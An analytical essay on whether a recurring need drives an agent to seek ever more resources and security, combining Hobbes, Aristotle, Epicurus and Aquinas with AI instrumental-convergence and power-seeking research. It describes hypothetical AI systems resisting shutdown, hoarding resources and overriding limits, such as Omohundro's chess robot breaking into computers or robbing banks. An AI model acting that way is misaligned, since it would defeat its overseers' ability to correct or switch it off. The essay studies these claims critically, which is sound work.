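# Recurring Needs and Unbounded Demand: Whether a Drive That Can Be Met Again and Again Leads an Agent to Seek Ever More

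## What a recurring need is, and four things that "unbounded" can mean

A recurring need is a want that an agent can meet in full but that later comes back, as hunger does after a meal. Philosophers and economists have long argued over whether an agent that has such a need and expects to go on living has reason to gather supplies and security without end, or whether a finite amount is enough. Since the late 2000s, artificial intelligence researchers have asked a related question about machines, which might run for far longer than any person lives.

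Take an agent that needs one ration of food a day and wants nothing else. If it eats a ration on Monday, it has everything it wants that day, and a second ration would do nothing for it. On Tuesday it needs one again. The agent could be a person, an animal or a machine that needs a daily charge instead of food.

An agent that has to deliver one parcel, by contrast, has a one-shot goal, which is over for good once the parcel arrives. An agent that has to keep a room warm has a maintenance goal, which requires holding some state in place over time and is never finished. Much of the disagreement starts because the daily ration resembles the parcel over a single day and the warm room over the whole series of days.

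Satiation is the point at which more of something no longer helps. The ration agent reaches it at one ration a day. If the agent eats *x* rations in a day, its score for that day is min(*x*, 1), so half a ration scores one half, while one ration and ten rations both score 1.

An agent's horizon is how far ahead its aims extend, which may be shorter than the time it will exist. A ration agent that will last a century, but whose aims stop at next Sunday, has no reason today to do anything about the food of its fiftieth year. Discounting works more gradually, by giving outcomes less weight the later they come. The usual method multiplies an outcome's value by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each day of delay. With γ = 0.99, a ration due in 100 days counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 of a ration today. The weights of an endless series of daily rations then add up to a finite sum,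 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the sum has no upper limit. Discounting limits the value the agent places on the series today, but the agent still eats a ration every day for as long as it lasts.

### Four quantities

Someone who calls a need "unbounded" may have any of these in mind:

- the amount the agent wants on one occasion;
- its total consumption over a lifetime;
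- the reserve it holds at any moment, that is, supplies it keeps now against needs it expects later;
- its control over the sources of supply, and over rivals who might cut them off.

The ration agent wants one ration a day, and will still want one a day in a thousand years. Its total consumption is 365 rations after a year and about 36,500 after a century, and it grows without limit if the agent never stops. A growing total therefore does not imply a growing appetite.

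Reserves and control do not follow from total consumption in the same way. Consumption is a flow, while a reserve is a stock whose required size depends on the gap between when supplies arrive and when the agent wants them. Suppose the agent lives for ten years, or 3,650 days, under each of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Wanted per day | Eaten in ten years | Largest reserve needed | Control needed |
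|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ration arrives every morning without fail | 1 | 3,650 | 1 | None |
| One shipment comes at the start and nothing afterwards | 1 | 3,650 | 3,650 | Enough to guard the store |
| A field yields one ration a day, and a neighbour may seize it | 1 | 3,650 | 1 | Enough to hold the field |

The appetite and the total are the same in every row, but the reserve differs by a factor of 3,650. Control ranges from none to whatever it takes to keep the neighbour out, which could be a fence or much more. Reserves and control can also partly replace each other. An agent with ten years of food in the cellar has little use for the field, and it would hardly need the cellar if the field were safe.

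If the ten years become forever, only the total changes in the first row, but no finite shipment is enough in the second. So the length of the agent's life does not determine whether its reserve or its control must grow. An argument that endless eating leads to endless accumulation needs another premise about how supplies fail (which makes the size of the reserve a problem in probability), how rivals behave, or how bad a missed meal is for the agent.

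### Why goals give reasons to seek means

The general argument that agents will accumulate anyway does not depend on hunger. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually achieve it better if it survives, has resources and keeps control of its situation. Instrumental pressure is the reason a goal gives an agent to seek these means, even if the agent does not value them for their own sake.

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) applied the argument to a chess robot. Its utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so futures in which that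 happens score very low, and the robot acquires the subgoal of preventing them. It also acquires the subgoals of getting more computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would pay for chess books and tutors. The utility function does not penalize breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them.

The philosopher Bostrom (2012) turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. Attaining certain things raises an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals (the things it wants for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals unaltered, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Survival matters because an agent with a goal that reaches into the future can usually help achieve that goal if it still exists.

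Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for these tendencies because it suggests a felt urge that willpower may or may not overcome. He observed that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The word causes confusion here because hunger is a drive in the everyday sense, while a policy of storing food against future hunger is a drive only in Omohundro's sense.

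We can't tell how much of something an agent will seek just from knowing that it is useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often made together: that certain means would help a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue them, and that those agents would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to survival, since an agent may have other goals, such as respect for human preferences, that conflict with staying switched on.

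This objection is strong for most real agents, but it doesn't apply to the ration agent, which by stipulation wants only one thing. This artificial agent is worth studying because no scruple or competing interest holds it back, so any limit on its pursuit of means has to come from the need itself or from what it takes to obtain the means.

A formal result in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows what the need itself can contribute. Suppose an agent gains new options while every old option stays available, at the same value and at no extra cost. Then the best expected result it can attain cannot go down:

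sup over Π₂ of V(π) ≥ sup over Π₁ of V(π), whenever Π₁ ⊆ Π₂,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are the sets of policies open to the agent before and after, V(π) is the expected value of following policy π, and "sup" is the highest value within reach. The sign is "at least as great as", and the two sides may be equal. In practice acquiring things also takes time and may provoke other people, and those costs can make the agent worse off.

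Suppose the ration agent is offered a second source of food. If its present delivery never fails, it can already eat every day, so the second source adds nothing. But if the delivery fails one day in ten and the agent cannot store food, a second source that fails equally often, and independently, raises its chance of eating on a given day from 0.9 to 0.99. A third raises it to 0.999. Each new source adds a tenth as much as the one before, and no number of them brings the chance to 1. The agent wants no more food than before, but its demand for sources no longer has an obvious stopping point, unless obtaining them takes resources.

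Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, then both associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, built a formal model of instrumental convergence in which seeking more also depends on what it takes to get more. The model divides the universe into regions, only some of which the agent cares about. According to the summary of their paper in Bensinger (2015), *From the MIRI Blog*, highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from the regions they are indifferent to, provided that the resources are useful enough to outweigh what it takes to extract them. An agent whose daily meal is certain does not meet this condition, while one with a 0.999 chance of a meal may or may not, depending on how much extraction takes.

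### Is a recurring need an unbounded goal?

Accounts of instrumental convergence commonly add that the pressure becomes dangerous when the goal is "unbounded" or "open-ended", meaning that the agent can never fully satisfy it. The chess robot has such a goal. It wants as many wins as possible, so there is always another win to pursue, and better play helps it win. Bostrom used a similar phrase for one special case. He expected an agent to place a very high value on improving its own intelligence if its final goals were "fairly unbounded" and it had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

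Neither he nor Omohundro made this a condition of the whole argument, however. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) claimed that space, time, free energy and matter help with almost all goals. Bostrom deliberately included goals that look small. He suggested that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use further resources to check and recheck that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check is worth far less than the last, but if the agent gives up nothing to get the resources and has nothing better to do, it keeps checking. He made the same point about an agent that cares only about one small volume of space, such as its home planet. It could still use material from elsewhere to build stronger defences around that planet, and might go on doing so indefinitely if each further acquisition kept getting easier.

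Discounting the future would not necessarily stop an agent from expanding. Bostrom argued that if an agent gives exponentially less weight to later outcomes, the discount shrinks the present value of the resources a distant expedition would use by the same factor as the present value of its benefits. An expedition that would be worth sending when the time came is therefore still worth planning for. He thought further accumulation may not be worthwhile for agents that lack efficient ways to acquire and use resources, or that have rivals of similar strength.

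So the qualification is less firm than it sounds, and even if one accepts it, it is hard to apply to a recurring need, because the result depends on what "fully satisfied" refers to. If it refers to an occasion, the ration agent satisfies its need every day and the goal is bounded. If it refers to the agent's whole future, there is always another day to provide for, so the goal is never finished, however many meals the agent has had. If it refers to the total score, the answer depends on the discount factor, since the total has a ceiling of 100 when γ = 0.99 and none when γ = 1.

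A ceiling on the score would not settle whether an agent seeks ever more. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts both survival and resources as forms of power and studies agents who face a finite set of possible final outcomes, so their utility has a maximum. He still finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals. But the claim may predict less than people expect, because one often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a full cellar may serve an agent that expects to live ten years better than a fertile field, but an agent that expects to live forever would want the field. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

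The question about the ration agent has three competing answers. The first, which derives from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, is that a recurring need makes every present provision insecure, so the agent has reason to seek ever more supplies and ever more power to protect them. The second is that the need sets its own limit, because an agent that wants one ration a day has enough once it can count on getting one every day, and any further craving must come from some other want. The third is that only one-shot goals are safe, because an ongoing goal, however little it requires each day, gives the agent a standing reason to keep itself in existence and to deal with whatever might interfere.

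## The view that a returning need becomes a demand for ever more security

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that no living person could attain the greatest good described by older moral philosophers, which would leave whoever reached it satisfied and at rest. Someone with no desires left, he thought, would be like someone whose senses had stopped. He saw happiness as a continual passage from one desired thing to the next. A person therefore wants to enjoy a thing more than once and, in Hobbes's words, "to assure forever the way of his future desire".

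Hobbes inferred in *Leviathan* that all people have a restless desire for power after power, which ends only when they die. By power he meant a person's present means of getting some future good, so riches, friends and a good reputation all count, and a stocked cellar would too. Some people may seek more power because they hope for greater pleasure or are never content with a moderate amount. But Hobbes argued that even someone content with moderate power has to acquire more, because he can't otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well that he already has. The argument therefore applies to the ration agent, which has no use for a second ration.

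Applied to a recurring need, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent wants its need met on every future occasion as well as today.
2. Whether that happens depends on means the agent holds now, such as a field, a store of food or a supplier.
3. The agent cannot assure the means it holds now without acquiring further means.
4. Those further means, once acquired, become part of what the agent holds and has to assure.
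5. So at every stage the agent has a reason to acquire more.

The argument depends on Premise 3, because an agent whose present means were already safe could want a ration on every future day, rely on those means for every one of those rations, and still have no reason to acquire anything else.

Hobbes defended premise 3 mainly by pointing to other people. He argued that someone content with modest bounds who only defends what he has will not last long among rivals who expand. His remedy was a ruler strong enough to restrain everybody. He also pointed to kings, who have the most power of anyone and still work to secure it, by laws at home and wars abroad. But kings are a weaker example than they seem. Hobbes added that once a king has secured his power, a new desire takes over, perhaps for fame, ease or admiration. So a king can apparently get enough security and then pursue something else,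 whereas the ration agent has no other wants.

Another of Hobbes's remarks supports the argument better. He wrote that riches and reputation are means of acquiring more of both, and he compared the growth of power to a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes. If he was right, each addition to an agent's means makes the next one easier to get, so an agent that is already quite safe would still find a little more safety worth seeking.

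### What it takes to hold something forever

A simple model shows how much difference it makes if the need recurs forever. Suppose the ration agent has a field that yields one ration a day, and each year a neighbour will seize it with probability 0.1. Each fence the agent builds halves that probability. With ten fences the risk is 0.1/2¹⁰, a little under one in 10,000 a year. The chance that the agent still has the field after 10,000 years is then about 38 per cent, and after 100,000 years it is about one in 17,000. Any fixed number of fences leaves a fixed yearly risk, so the agent is certain to lose the field eventually.

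To have any chance of keeping the field for all time, the agent must lower the risk year after year. If *p*ₜ is the risk in year *t*, the chance of never losing the field is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…,

and this is above zero only if the risks *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … add up to a finite sum. A risk of 0.1/*t*² in year *t* is low enough, and gives the agent about an 84 per cent chance of holding the field forever. It needs about 2 log₂ *t* fences by year *t*, which is 20 fences after a thousand years and 40 after a million. So the demand for fences has no upper limit, as Hobbes's argument implies. However, an agent that adds 20 fences over 999,000 years is hardly restless. It would have to build faster if the neighbour were also getting stronger.

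An agent that discounts the future may stop seeking more security. Suppose it multiplies the value of food by 0.99 for each year of delay. A field that it could never lose is then worth 100 years' food to it today, and a field with ten fences is worth about 99. An eleventh fence would add about half a year's food, and all the fences after the tenth would together add less than one year's. If a fence takes half a year's food to build, the agent stops at ten. If fences take nothing to build, it never has a reason to stop.

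Premise 3 is therefore strongest for an agent that cares about the distant future as much as the present, or that gives up almost nothing to get further means. Hobbes was writing about people, who die within decades and must give something up for what they acquire.

### One want that never fills up

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a modern version of the argument on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. They answer the title question of *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* with "Probably not."

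Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that a set of preferences can never be fully satisfied if even one of them is open-ended. A person can get enough oxygen, for example, but may always want to make the world better. Suppose an agent's score is min(*x*, 1) + *w* × log(1 + *y*), where *x* is its daily ration and *y* is the amount of something it always wants more of. Once it has its full ration, it puts every further resource into *y*, however small the weight *w* is. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI might satisfy most of its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant and still prefer to use everything else in the universe because of one remaining goal.

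Proponents of this view also argue that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one has no limit. If an agent had 100 separate preferences, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was insatiable would be about 87 per cent.

The arithmetic is right, but the extra want causes all the accumulation. An agent with two capped needs, say food and water, scores min(*x*, 1) + min(*z*, 1), which never exceeds 2. An agent with a thousand such needs consumes more each day, but its appetite is still limited. Adding preferences together therefore shows only that a recurring need doesn't stop an agent from seeking ever more if it also has some other want that can never be fully satisfied, as most people do and a complicated AI might. It doesn't show that the recurring need is itself unbounded.

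A mixed set of preferences can also include preferences against taking more, like the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing banks. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such preferences would be enough. Many people care about chimpanzees and try to protect them, yet chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood. People can keep the territory they have and also move into the chimpanzees' territory, so they do both. How well the comparison applies depends on how strongly the agent prefers to leave others alone, and a strong enough preference would outweigh a weak but insatiable preference for more.

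Their second argument applies directly to the ration agent. They argue that an AI with even one thing it wishes to defend until the end of time will prefer to spend the universe's resources on gathering matter and building defences, in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one particular car red could build defences around the car so that nobody could ever paint it blue. They make a similar argument about a goal that an AI is never certain it has achieved. An endless series of daily rations is something to defend until the end of time, and the fences show why no fixed defence would be enough.

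#### The case of oxygen

Oxygen, their own example of a want that can be satisfied, is also a recurring need, and a more pressing one than food. They write that a diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people who have enough air stop worrying about it and do not keep a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters. The need returns within seconds for as long as a person lives, yet almost nobody tries to secure a supply for the next decade.

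So the return of a need isn't enough to produce accumulation, even when missing one occasion would be fatal. Air and food differ on premise 3, because a person on land can count on air without acquiring anything further, while a farmer can't count on the harvest in the same way. When the supply of air does become uncertain, people prepare for it. A diver carries a tank sized for the dive, with some margin, and doesn't keep adding tanks.

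Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that people make no effort to secure oxygen because they plan only decades ahead. An agent that intended to breathe for billions of years could not assume that the atmosphere would last that long, so it would have reason to secure a supply. This is a fair answer, but it puts the same want under both of their headings. A desire for oxygen is satiable if it covers only the breaths a person normally thinks about, but if it covers every future breath, the agent has a supply to defend until the end of time. Whether a recurring need calls for endless defences then depends on how far ahead the agent plans and how much weight it gives to the distant future.

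#### Why stopping may not last

An agent that stops building fences because they take too much effort might find an easier way to get them. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind to do all their work. They argue that a lazy AI would have no objection to doing this, or to removing its own laziness, if it took little enough effort. They conclude that AIs that settle for "good enough" are not a stable equilibrium.

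The ration agent could do something similar. If it can build a robot by giving up half a year's food, and the robot then keeps building fences without needing anything more from the agent, the agent gives up food once instead of endlessly. The robot may never stop building, even though the agent wants no more than before. The agent would also have to consider whether the robot might one day take the field, a risk that fences did not pose.

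In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe both the lazy person and the sum of preferences as simplifications of a reason that is harder to convey. They think planning that pushes the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure than planning that pushes a little, stops, and also avoids building anything that would push harder. They expect that training an AI to stop early would produce only a superficial patch, which would not survive as the AI became more capable and modified itself. They base this prediction on what they regard as a recurring lesson of research on the problem. If it is correct, a recurring need would be as dangerous as any other goal, but not because it recurs.

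### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace this kind of informal argument with proofs. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states, choosing an action at each step and collecting a reward that depends on its state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the highest total discounted reward. The theorems concern what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions, each representing a different goal.

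They define an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

V*(*s*, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can earn starting from state *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

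Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets that state's reward, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state can pick the better of the two, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

"Most reward functions" also has a special meaning. Turner and colleagues shuffle a reward function so that the same rewards land on different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many shuffled versions count for it as against it. They proved that if one state offers a copy of all the options another offers, and perhaps more, it has at least as much power for most reward functions. Under stricter conditions on the layout of the environment, moving towards the larger set of options is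 also optimal for most reward functions, at any discount factor.

The shutdown result concerns patient agents. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state that the agent can enter but never leave. In a simple example, an agent can either switch itself off or walk down a corridor to three rooms and stay in whichever it likes. Every state, including "off", has a random reward.

An agent with γ = 0 cares only about its next step, so it switches itself off whenever being off has a higher reward than the corridor, which happens half the time. An agent with γ very close to 1 gives the corridor's reward almost no weight, because it will spend nearly all its time wherever it ends up. It switches itself off only if being off has a higher reward than all three rooms. This happens a quarter of the time with three rooms, and one time in 1,001 with a thousand.

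The formal version covers agents with γ = 1, which maximize their average reward over the long run. For most reward functions, such agents do not settle in any one given state if they could stay in others permanently, so they avoid shutdown, a state they could never leave. In Pac-Man, a player about to be caught by a ghost on the left has thousands of possible futures in the other directions, so going left is rarely best, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's score. Turner and colleagues showed that any strict difference in power between two actions persists for γ just below 1, but left the matching claim about optimal behaviour to future work.

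The theorem isn't needed to show that the ration agent would avoid shutdown, since the agent gets no rations when it is off. It is less clear what it would do next. Turner and colleagues also consider an agent that receives a reward in only one state, and its optimal policy is to go there and stay. If a ration arrives in that state every morning, an infinitely patient ration agent would go there, resist anyone who tried to switch it off, and gather nothing. So an agent can try to stay in existence without accumulating resources, even in the model that supports the claim about avoiding shutdown.

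### From staying on to gathering resources

In their discussion, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents, those with γ close to 1, will usually gather resources as a way of gaining power, and that other agents in the same environment will be worse off for it. They present this as an extrapolation. They note that their theorems cover only finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and only optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have. They also say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents.

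Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues move from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources "without extended argument". He considers two ways of filling the gap. The first is that an agent might take as many resources as possible to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. But Thorstad cites J. Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could also close options, by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. The second is to call any agent that keeps its options open power-seeking by definition. Thorstad replies that power in that sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which an agent can want in order to save the whales or drink green tea.

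He also doubts that we can learn much by counting reward functions. Suppose designers add Dreamland, a set of connected states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Then either designers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland's states as one because they are so similar. If the agent would treat them as one, the number of states was a poor guide to what it would do.

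His other example is an agent that values being off at 3 and nothing else above 2. It switches itself off, even though most shuffled versions of its values would have kept it running. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this complaint. They concede that designers try to choose good reward functions and don't pick them at random, but argue that it may be hard to find ones that do not reward harmful power-seeking.

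This criticism weakens the argument about recurring needs more than the argument for AI risk in general. Counting shuffled goals is useful when nobody knows what an agent wants, but we know exactly what the ration agent wants. Anyone who thinks it would accumulate has to show this from that want and the agent's circumstances.

Tarsney's partial reply to Thorstad's 2024 criticism of these theorems comes closer to doing that. Tarsney drops the Markov model and treats an agent's position as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the larger one. If the larger position extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent could improve its chances whatever it wanted, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer it and will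 run some risk to reach it. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power can have this effect, though he admits that treating them as useful for every possible end is an idealization.

His result leads back to premise 3. One position cannot extend another in every direction if the other already lets the agent get some outcome for certain, because nothing improves on certainty. So on this result, an agent that can already be certain of eating every day has no reason to want more resources. An agent with a 0.999 chance of eating every day may well have a reason, and the result also suggests how strong it is. Suppose the agent can try to raise its chance to 0.9999, but will be left with nothing if it fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 9 in 10,000. To go from 0.9999 to 0.99999, the agent would accept a chance of failure of at most about 9 in 100,000.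 It prefers a safer position as long as any risk remains, but it will accept less and less danger to reach one. If it can take the next step without risking or giving up anything, it has no reason to hold back.

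## The view that recurring needs have a natural limit

Unlike Hobbes, several much earlier philosophers concluded that recurring needs have a natural limit. Aristotle argued in *The Politics*, in the fourth century BC, that a household needs only a limited amount of property. A generation later, Epicurus taught in *Principal Doctrines* that what nature requires is limited and easy to get. In the thirteenth century, the theologian Thomas Aquinas explained in *Concupiscence*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, that a desire can return forever without being infinite at any one time. All three thought that people who accumulate endlessly are pursuing something other than what they need.

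### A finite want that returns forever

Aquinas used "concupiscence" to mean the desire for anything pleasant to the senses, whether or not the desire is sinful. Robert Miner's 2024 translation of *Question 30* translates it as "desire". Some of these desires, such as those for food and drink, are natural and shared with other animals, because food and drink suit any animal's nature. Others, such as the desire for riches, are found only in people, who can judge something to be good even though it goes beyond what nature requires.

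Aquinas argued that natural desire can't be actually infinite, because nature always aims at a definite amount, and nobody wants an infinite meal. But it can be infinite "via succession", because food and other bodily goods run out, so a person who has eaten will want food again. He cited the Gospel of John, where Jesus tells a Samaritan woman at a well that whoever drinks its water will be thirsty again. In the next verse Jesus offers her water that ends thirst for good, which would turn a recurring need into a goal that only has to be met once.

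The ration agent's total consumption is infinite only in this successive sense. Even if the agent never dies, it never wants an infinite amount on any one day. So Aquinas could accept everything Hobbes said about the return of desire and still deny that anyone's hunger is boundless.

Aquinas also answered a worry that Hobbes would later turn into a theory of happiness. The worry is that if desires never end, nobody can ever be pleased, because nobody reaches the last one. Aquinas replied that a person can enjoy each thing as it comes without getting everything they desire. Desire is for what is absent, and the appetite comes to rest in a thing once it is present. Monday's ration therefore satisfies the agent on Monday, regardless of what happens on Tuesday.

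Epicurus had already made a similar point about a single occasion. He taught that bodily pleasure stops increasing once the pain of want is gone, and after that can only vary. This is the score min(*x*, 1), with 1 as the amount that ends hunger. In the *Vatican Sayings*, a collection of his maxims that Peter Saint-Andre translated in 2010, he blamed the idea of an insatiable stomach on a false opinion about how much filling it needs. Another saying is that everyone leaves life just as they were when newly born. Saint-Andre calls it cryptic, but takes it to mean that essential needs never change, so that a dying person, like a baby, needs only not to be hungry, thirsty or cold. On that reading, the limit on appetite stays the same throughout life.

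However, next year's ration is also absent, and an agent that can think about next year may want it now. Aquinas held that reason can consider one thing after another without end, and he used this to explain why people desire riches without limit. The same ability lets the ration agent consider all its future meals together. Its hunger is finite, but that does not by itself limit its plan, which covers all of those meals.

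### How much property a need calls for

Whether such a plan requires endless supplies depends on how means relate to ends, a question Aristotle addressed. He described the family as an association that supplies everyday wants, and he said its head must either find the necessities of life at hand or provide a store of them. He disagreed with the Athenian statesman Solon, who had written in a poem that no limit to riches has been fixed for human beings. Aristotle defined wealth as a number of instruments for use in a household or a state, and he argued that no craft needs instruments that are unlimited in number or size. Doctors, for example, pursue health without limit, but that end limits the means they use.

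Aristotle traced endless acquisition to the invention of coin. Households with too much wine and too little corn originally bartered with others and stopped when they had enough. Coins were easier to carry than goods, so they made long-distance trade easier. Some people then learned to trade for profit, with coin as both the starting point and the goal. A trader whose goal is coin always has a reason to get more, while a householder who sells wine to buy corn does not. Since both use the same property, people confuse the two activities and come to think that a household exists to make money. He recalled the legendary king Midas, who turned everything set before him into gold and could have starved despite his wealth.

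Aquinas adopted this as a second explanation of why some desires have limits. People who want riches for their own sake want them without end, while people who want them for the necessities of life want only enough to meet those needs. But he also held that the desire for an end is always unlimited, because a person who wants health for its own sake wants better health more than worse health. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that natural desire is finite. The desire for a daily ration can still be finite, since one ration ends the day's hunger and a larger one is no better. Security is more like health, because the chance of eating can always be slightly improved until it is certain. By Aquinas's rule, an agent that came to value security for its own sake would want it without limit.

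#### What sets the limit

Modern scholars disagree about the source of Aristotle's limit. The historian S. Todd Lowry holds that it applies as long as a person seeks money only to buy goods for use. DesRoches (2014), in *On Aristotle's Natural Limit*, objects that this makes the limit depend on what a person happens to choose. He argues that Aristotle derived it from the good life, or *eudaimonia* (human flourishing). On his reading, a person below a minimum of wealth has to live a life of toil, and a person above a maximum cannot be fully happy. These limits hold for anyone capable of flourishing, which for Aristotle meant free adult men, and a man who exceeds the maximum has a defect of character.

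DesRoches also rejects Joel Kaye's claim that Aristotle saw no natural limit to the desire for riches, and Moses Finley's suggestion that unlimited money-making falls outside ethics. He largely agrees with Scott Meikle and Charles Griswold, who both tie the limit to the good life. But he goes further than Meikle does in print. He argues that a person devoted to making money cannot flourish, because the pursuit is an excess, and therefore a vice, and because it can crowd out friendship and autonomy.

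If Lowry is right, the limit applies directly to the ration agent, which wants food only in order to eat it, but if DesRoches is right, it doesn't, because the agent has no conception of a good life in which food is only one part. DesRoches says that anyone who talks of getting enough has to answer the question "getting enough for what?" The ration agent wants enough for a ration on every day it will ever live, and if it never dies, the total may not be finite. DesRoches's reading fits the text better, since Aristotle rejected Solon's line by appealing to the amount of property "needed for a good life". But on this reading, Aristotle gives less support to the view that a need has a limit even without a conception of a good life.

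Aristotle also remarks in the *Politics* (in Joe Sachs's translation) that a small expense, repeated often, wastes away a property without the owner noticing. He compares this oversight to the fallacy that if each thing is small, all of them together are small too. A family that lived off one inheritance and earned nothing would eventually use it up, however modest its meals. His limit on the household's store therefore assumes that something keeps refilling it.

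### Living well and living forever

Aristotle described people who think they ought to increase their money without limit "or at any rate not to lose it". He said they think this because they care about living but not about living well. The wish not to lose what one has also fits the person in Hobbes who would be content with moderate power but can't be sure of keeping it.

The meaning of Aristotle's next remark depends on the translation. In Benjamin Jowett's version of *The Politics*, these people's desires in general are unlimited, so they want unlimited means of satisfying them. Sachs's translation has "that desire", which refers back to the desire to live, and another translation, *A Treatise on Government*, has "this desire". Aquinas quoted the sentence as being about desire in general but applied it only to desires that go beyond nature. If Sachs is right, Aristotle thought that the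 wish simply to go on living has no limit and leads people to want unlimited means. That is close to Hobbes's conclusion, but Aristotle, unlike Hobbes, thought that a sensible person has a better aim, which needs only moderate property.

None of these versions makes clear whether the wish is to live forever or only to cling to life without asking what it is for. Aristotle did not expect people to stop clinging to life. Elsewhere in the *Politics* he observed that most people endure great suffering to stay alive, as if life had a natural sweetness. The ration agent wants only its ration, so it is "intent upon living only" and resembles his hoarder more than his householder.

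Epicurus argued against the wish for a longer life. He taught in *Principal Doctrines* that unlimited and limited time contain equal pleasure, if one measures the limits of pleasure by reason. The body takes pleasure to be unlimited and would need unlimited time to supply it. A mind that understands the body's limit and has got rid of its fears about the future can make life complete without unlimited time. He also argued that death is not an evil, because a body that has broken down into its elements feels nothing.

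So Epicurus could not have accepted a score that adds up daily rations, on which a century of full meals counts ten times as much as a decade. An average over the days lived would suit him better, because both lives then score 1 and the agent gains nothing by lasting longer. But averaging can give the agent a reason to die early. If the delivery fails one day in ten and the agent can't store food, it expects an average of 0.9 if it goes on living, while an agent that is fed on its first day and then stops existing has an average of exactly 1. Epicurus did not want people to welcome death. He wrote in the *Vatican Sayings* that a person with many good reasons to leave life is altogether worthless. His position seems to need a want that applies only while the agent is alive and gives it no reason to lengthen or shorten its life.

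Another saying in the Vatican collection gives a different reason for not trying to live forever. In the version on Epicurism.info's *The Vatican Sayings*, people can protect themselves against other afflictions, but where death is concerned they all live in "a city without walls". Saint-Andre omits this saying from his translation, which excludes those commonly attributed to other authors. The saying gives a reason to stop seeking protection from death only to creatures that are certain to die. An agent that could postpone its end indefinitely might find such protection worth seeking. Epicurus's own claim about time does not depend on mortality, so it is the stronger argument in the case of a very long-lived agent.

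### How sure the supply has to be

The strongest objection to the view that needs have a natural limit rests on Hobbes's premise that people cannot assure the means they already have. Aristotle relied on nature to provide those means. He noted that some animals produce, along with their young, enough food to last until the young can feed themselves, and that others feed their young on milk. He inferred that plants exist for the sake of animals, and animals for the sake of people. The means of life, he wrote, "must be provided beforehand by nature", and the head of a household uses what nature supplies, as a weaver uses wool.

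Aristotle thought a household's needs and property had a natural limit, but he counted slaves as part of that property and war as a natural way of acquiring things. He thought such a war was just when waged against people who were meant by nature to be ruled but refused to submit. A limit on how much an agent needs therefore doesn't limit what it will do to meet that need, although the two limits are easy to confuse.

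Aristotle had a reply to the idea that ordinary needs drive people to seek power. In a passage included in *The Complete Aristotle*, he wrote that the greatest crimes come from excess and not from necessity, and that men do not become tyrants to avoid being cold. This is a good guess about the motives of actual tyrants, but it doesn't answer Hobbes, on whose account a man who already has a coat might seek power to stop others from taking it.

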